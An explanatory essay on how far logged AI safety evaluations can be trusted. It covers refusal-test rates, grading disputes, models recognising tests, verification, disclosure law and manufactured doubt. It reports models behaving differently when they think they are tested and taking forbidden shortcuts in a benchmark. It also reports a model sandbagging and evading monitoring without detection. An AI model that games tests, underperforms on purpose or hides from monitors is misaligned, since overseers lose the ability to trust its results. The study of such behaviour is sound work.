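The 600 requests may not resemble the harmful requests that real users send. Suppose 500 are blunt and 100 are disguised as homework or fiction, and the model complied with two of the blunt ones (0.4%) and ten of the disguised ones (10%). At those rates, it would comply with about 0.9% of real users' harmful requests if one in twenty is disguised, and 5.2% if half are. Anyone with the log can calculate both figures, but only data on actual use, which the developer holds, could show which is closer to the actual rate.

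According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its main safety tests around difficult conversations that its existing models handled badly. The card warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also ran the tests without the filters that protect the released product. Both choices probably make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use. But the newest model has an advantage on one set of *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), because they came from software that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI therefore expected those models to score lower. A log could verify every score and still leave open how much of the improvement comes from the choice of prompts.

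Critics can also challenge how the grader defines harm. OpenAI's main measure is whether a reply breaks the company's own safety policies, while one of its jailbreak tests measures whether the reply could meaningfully help someone do harm. Suppose 20 of the 588 replies marked as refusals in the refusal test include general advice on how phishing works. A critic could count these as compliance and report 32 of 600, or 5.3%. Using the same transcripts, the developer might answer that four of the 12 replies it marked as compliance are too clumsy to deceive anyone, which would leave 8, or 1.3%.

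Whether a response is harmful can depend on facts outside the transcript. Petrie and colleagues concede that their proposed hardware could not determine whether someone searching a computer system for weaknesses intends to repair or exploit them. A fraudster could also send the same request for a phishing email as a bank training its staff to spot fraud.

Even people who accept the requests and the grading rule may disagree about whether a 2% compliance rate is low enough. The confidence interval extends to about 3.5%, above the developer's limit of 3%. A model with a true rate of exactly 3% would comply with 12 or fewer of 600 requests about 9% of the time. With 24 compliances in 1,200 requests, the interval would end just below 3%. But more data cannot show what the limit should be. If users send a million harmful requests a month, a 2% rate means 20,000 harmful replies, which may be tolerable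 if they are crude insults but not if they are instructions for making a nerve agent.

Evaluators disagree about how much such tests reveal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers these tests among the industry's best evidence about safety. The developer can answer much of the criticism by limiting its claim to the kinds of requests it tested.

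### Models that detect tests

A model may also refuse a request because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A test may look artificial if it makes a harmful request with no context and a generic victim, or if a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers.

Recent models often recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic examines a model's internal states for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. According to a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the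 American level within a few months.

These figures do not show whether detecting a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about the direction or size of the effect. Some evidence suggests that refusal tests make models look safer than they are. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cooperated more with human misuse when researchers suppressed internal signals linked to tests and monitoring. Even then, its overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two earlier models.

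peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried adding a sentence that told Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, on which OpenAI relies, found the opposite pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the study compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4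 percentage points.

This may be because the models guessed wrongly what the test measured. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

A critic can object to almost any reassuring result, without any effort, by saying that the model may have recognized it was being tested. Sometimes the objection is justified. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, according to the news site Transformer.

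The developer can record the model's reasoning along with its replies. Suppose the reasoning mentions a test in 400 of the 600 runs, and the model complies in 2 of those and in 10 of the other 200. Compliance rates of 0.5% and 5% would suggest that detection matters, but blunt requests may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. The reasoning also doesn't always show whether the model detected a test. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 does not always verbalise its awareness, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

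An experiment would give stronger evidence. The developer could preregister a second run with an added sentence telling the model it is being tested. If the count fell from 12 to 2, detection would clearly matter. If it stayed at 12, either detection has little effect or the model had already recognised the first run as a test.

Anthropic is also making its tests more realistic, for instance by starting from real internal transcripts. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, suggests adding evidence from inside the model. It proposes that by 2028 developers could send EU regulators a certificate from a 72-hour audit in an enclave. The certificate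 would show how reliably auditors can read certain internal signals and what happens when they disable the parts of the model involved. A log could preserve the certificate, but experts would still have to agree on what the signals mean.

### When verification creates misplaced trust

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that verification can weaken accountability. They start from the pressure to release products quickly, which tempts developers to exaggerate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they built them. Outsiders have little access for checking these claims, and companies defend the restrictions by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Researchers have responded with cryptographic and statistical methods that verify specific claims despite the limited access.

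These methods require researchers to translate a complicated governance question into one that a computer can answer. Paris and colleagues contend that these translations depend on assumptions that researchers share but have not examined, and which lead to systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public then trusts a process that does not deserve trust.

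Suppose, for example, that a charity consults the refusal test when deciding whether it can safely recommend the model to pensioners. A cryptographer can prove only something narrower, such as that weights with a certain hash produced 12 compliances in 600 requests. A dishonest developer can choose easy requests, obtain a valid proof and advertise "cryptographically verified safety", and the charity might then ask fewer questions than it would have without the proof.

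A record of human approval can be equally misleading. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a system at the health insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A tamper-evident log could have correctly shown that a doctor approved every rejection. The article argues that accountability depends on whether the people affected can challenge a decision and force a correction.

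Defenders of verification can reply that developers could choose easy requests with or without a proof, and that the proof at least rules out altered numbers and substituted models. They also acknowledge the limits of verification. Brundage and colleagues called verifiable claims only "one crucial step" towards earning trust. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding on-site inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the technical methods before states rely on them.

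Paris and colleagues do not reject verification either, and call for combining technical and non-technical methods. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether audiences will notice limits that specialists take for granted. Developers can help by repeating the exact wording of the logged claim wherever they mention the proof. *Position* recommends that regulators demand only assurances that current methods can support, because people routinely treat informative but weak evidence as more conclusive than it is.

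### Records that change the work they describe

A log may also change the testing it is meant to record. *Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, bases this argument on a theory Philip Agre published in 1993. In Agre's account, an organisation makes an activity trackable by dividing it into units a computer can store and writing rules for combining them. It then makes staff follow the rules, installs tools to collect the records, and uses the records to adjust the rules, so people end up reorganising the activity to suit the record.

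Chappidi and colleagues give the example of employers that track office attendance with entry cards. Some employees responded by "coffee badging", or coming in just long enough to register. Amazon then began to count only visits of at least two hours.

If a log has fields for separate requests, replies and verdicts, evaluation teams may choose tests that fit those fields over long conversations in which a danger emerges gradually. If buyers rank developers by their logged compliance rates, developers may train models to refuse anything that resembles a logged request.

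Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of these described the changes as positive. Some said staff had become more careful. But 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

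These results show that record-keeping can both improve and distort work, but not how often it would distort AI evaluations. The respondents came from an online panel, most had no more than five years' experience in their roles, and they described many kinds of record. An append-only log would expose the audit trick if staff had logged the original information, but not work they avoided recording, such as a worrying result they discussed only in person.

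Organisations can limit the damage by regularly checking that the record still describes the activity properly, as Chappidi and colleagues suggest. They could also restrict how records are used to monitor employees, a practice that 47% of respondents reported. Testers who expect a log to affect their pay have a stronger reason to manipulate it.

### Three gaps in disclosure rules

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in laws that require developers to describe their training data. One is a *specification gap*, which exists when the required information cannot serve the law's purpose. For example, California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of their data, including whether it contains copyrighted material, but it doesn't give a novelist a way to find out whether a developer used her book.

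The same gap affects evaluations. A developer could log 600 requests and replies in full, and a reader still could not tell whether the model had already seen those requests during training. According to Shen and colleagues, checking this requires, at a minimum, being able to ask whether a particular item was in the training data.

An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody ensures that companies disclose the information and that it is accurate. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned random sampling. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation. Full disclosure could also help copyright owners sue, so a developer may reasonably prefer the small penalty.

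An *impact gap* exists when accurate information does not change anyone's behaviour. Readers may not understand it, or every available product may have the same fault. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, partly because over-reporting was less likely to be penalised. An AI developer could similarly add a warning about phishing to every product without changing its models.

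A public log mainly helps with enforcement, because it makes missing and altered entries easier to detect. Critics can also check an evaluation more easily than a training-data summary, because they can send the model new requests if they have access to it. They can't use its replies to establish whether the people in the training data gave their consent.

Shen and colleagues want to improve disclosure rather than abandon it. They recommend rules with a clear purpose, a standard format and support for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits. For the refusal test, a regulator would need to decide what readers should be able to do with the log before deciding what the developer must record.

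### Critics in bad faith

A critic who wants to discredit a true claim can shift to whatever the record does not cover. When the hashes show that nobody changed the numbers, she can say the requests were easy. If the developer shows they were difficult, she can say the grader was lenient, and after an independent regrading she can say the model detected that it was being tested. Any of these objections might be correct, and an honest critic could raise them all. But the developer may need weeks to answer an objection that she can make in one sentence.

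Besides the worst replies, a hostile critic can quote harmless oddities from a detailed record out of context. If one transcript in a hundred contains a strange remark, a repeated request or a correction by the grader, 600 transcripts will contain about six. A critic can also misuse honest corrections. In the change log for its Astra system card, OpenAI disclosed that on 22 September 2026 it revised its scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier test. A critic could present this as evidence that none of the card's scores are reliable.

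The tobacco industry is the usual example of *manufactured doubt*. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the phrase "doubt is our product". *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an essay on AI policy, describes how tobacco companies invested for decades in research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

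Hiscott worries that AI companies could use the same method against evidence that their products are dangerous. OpenAI's warning that difficult tests do not represent ordinary traffic is reasonable, but another company could say the same to dismiss an outsider's accurate finding. This would be subtler than exploiting the liar's dividend by calling a genuine transcript fake, and nobody could refute it with a hash.

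The comparison with tobacco has limits. Hiscott acknowledges that some leading figures in AI publicise the risks of their own technology, though a cynic might say they hope to persuade governments to rely on them for guidance. Tobacco companies disputed a large body of evidence about one familiar product, whereas evidence about an AI model may be out of date within months, so doubts about AI are more often genuine. People may also manufacture doubt about a developer's reassuring claim when that claim is true.

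Critics could show good faith by stating in advance what evidence would satisfy them. Suppose a critic says the requests were too easy. Before the developer runs any new tests, she could log 100 harder requests and the compliance rate that would change her mind. If the result meets her standard and she immediately raises another objection, readers can take this into account. The developer should likewise state in advance which result would make it withdraw its claim. Neither side can be forced to do this, but readers may reasonably give less weight to whoever refuses.

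### Evidence for people who cannot check it

More transparency does not necessarily produce more trust, nor should it always. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness. She argued that people need to be able to trust those who deserve it, and that publishing more information may not help them do so. Information that people cannot assess does not help them judge, and those who expect everything they write to become public may write more evasively.

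Few customers can check a consistency proof, let alone a zero-knowledge proof. The rest rely on software written by others and on experts who say the method is sound. A log therefore moves their trust from the developer to the people who check its claims. This is an improvement if many independent people check, because one honest expert can publish a failed proof and the others can confirm it.

The improvement is smaller for someone who suspects that the experts all share the same interests. Hiscott cites a 2020 study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point been funded or employed by large technology companies. Such ties may affect an expert's judgement about whether 600 requests were realistic, which customers also have to take on trust, but they do not make a mathematical proof less valid.

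O'Neill's argument is a reason to give people evidence they can use. The charity for pensioners might learn more from ten randomly chosen requests and replies, with someone available to answer questions, than from a complete set of proofs. The developer could also promise a refund if an agreed independent test finds that its model exceeds the 3% limit. The charity could then see that the developer would lose money if its claim were false, without needing to understand the cryptography.

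### Small developers and candid testing

Logging costs small developers a larger share of their revenue. Hashing is nearly free, but somebody may have to read the transcripts and remove personal or dangerous material. If this costs $2,400 for a test with 600 transcripts, 20 such tests would cost $48,000. That is about 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but nearly 10% for one that earns $500,000. Shen and colleagues warn against disclosure rules that overburden small companies without changing what large ones do.

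Legislators can exempt small developers from most duties, as California and New York do. Developers can also log hashes at first and prepare transcripts only if a dispute begins. Hiscott adds that rules about documenting and reporting burden companies much less than rules about which products they may sell. But large buyers could refuse to consider any claim without a full public record, and a small developer with a safe model might then lose the sale.

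Logging may also discourage candid internal testing. Suppose an engineer sends an unfinished model the 50 most dangerous requests she can think of, and it complies with 30. The test is useful because the developer can fix the problem before release. But if she had to log the run publicly, a critic could announce that the model "fails 60% of safety tests", and a lawyer could cite the result as proof that the company knew of the danger. Her manager might prefer that she never ran the test. Chappidi and colleagues describe similar behaviour among people who minimise their contact with activities that leave a record.

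One remedy is to exempt exploratory tests, but a developer could then label every unflattering run exploratory. Mislabelling runs would help the developer much less if an outside evaluator wrote 600 new requests after the developer had committed to a model, and the developer had to log the single official run. The developer could not have picked a lucky result from earlier private runs, because the requests did not yet exist. Staff could test freely beforehand, but outsiders would not learn about dangerous behaviour that the developer found and failed to fix.

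A company that had to publish every experiment might run fewer of those that could expose problems with its models. Publication does not always make companies less candid, though. OpenAI's system card discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can deliberately underperform without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring, but OpenAI chose to publish those findings.
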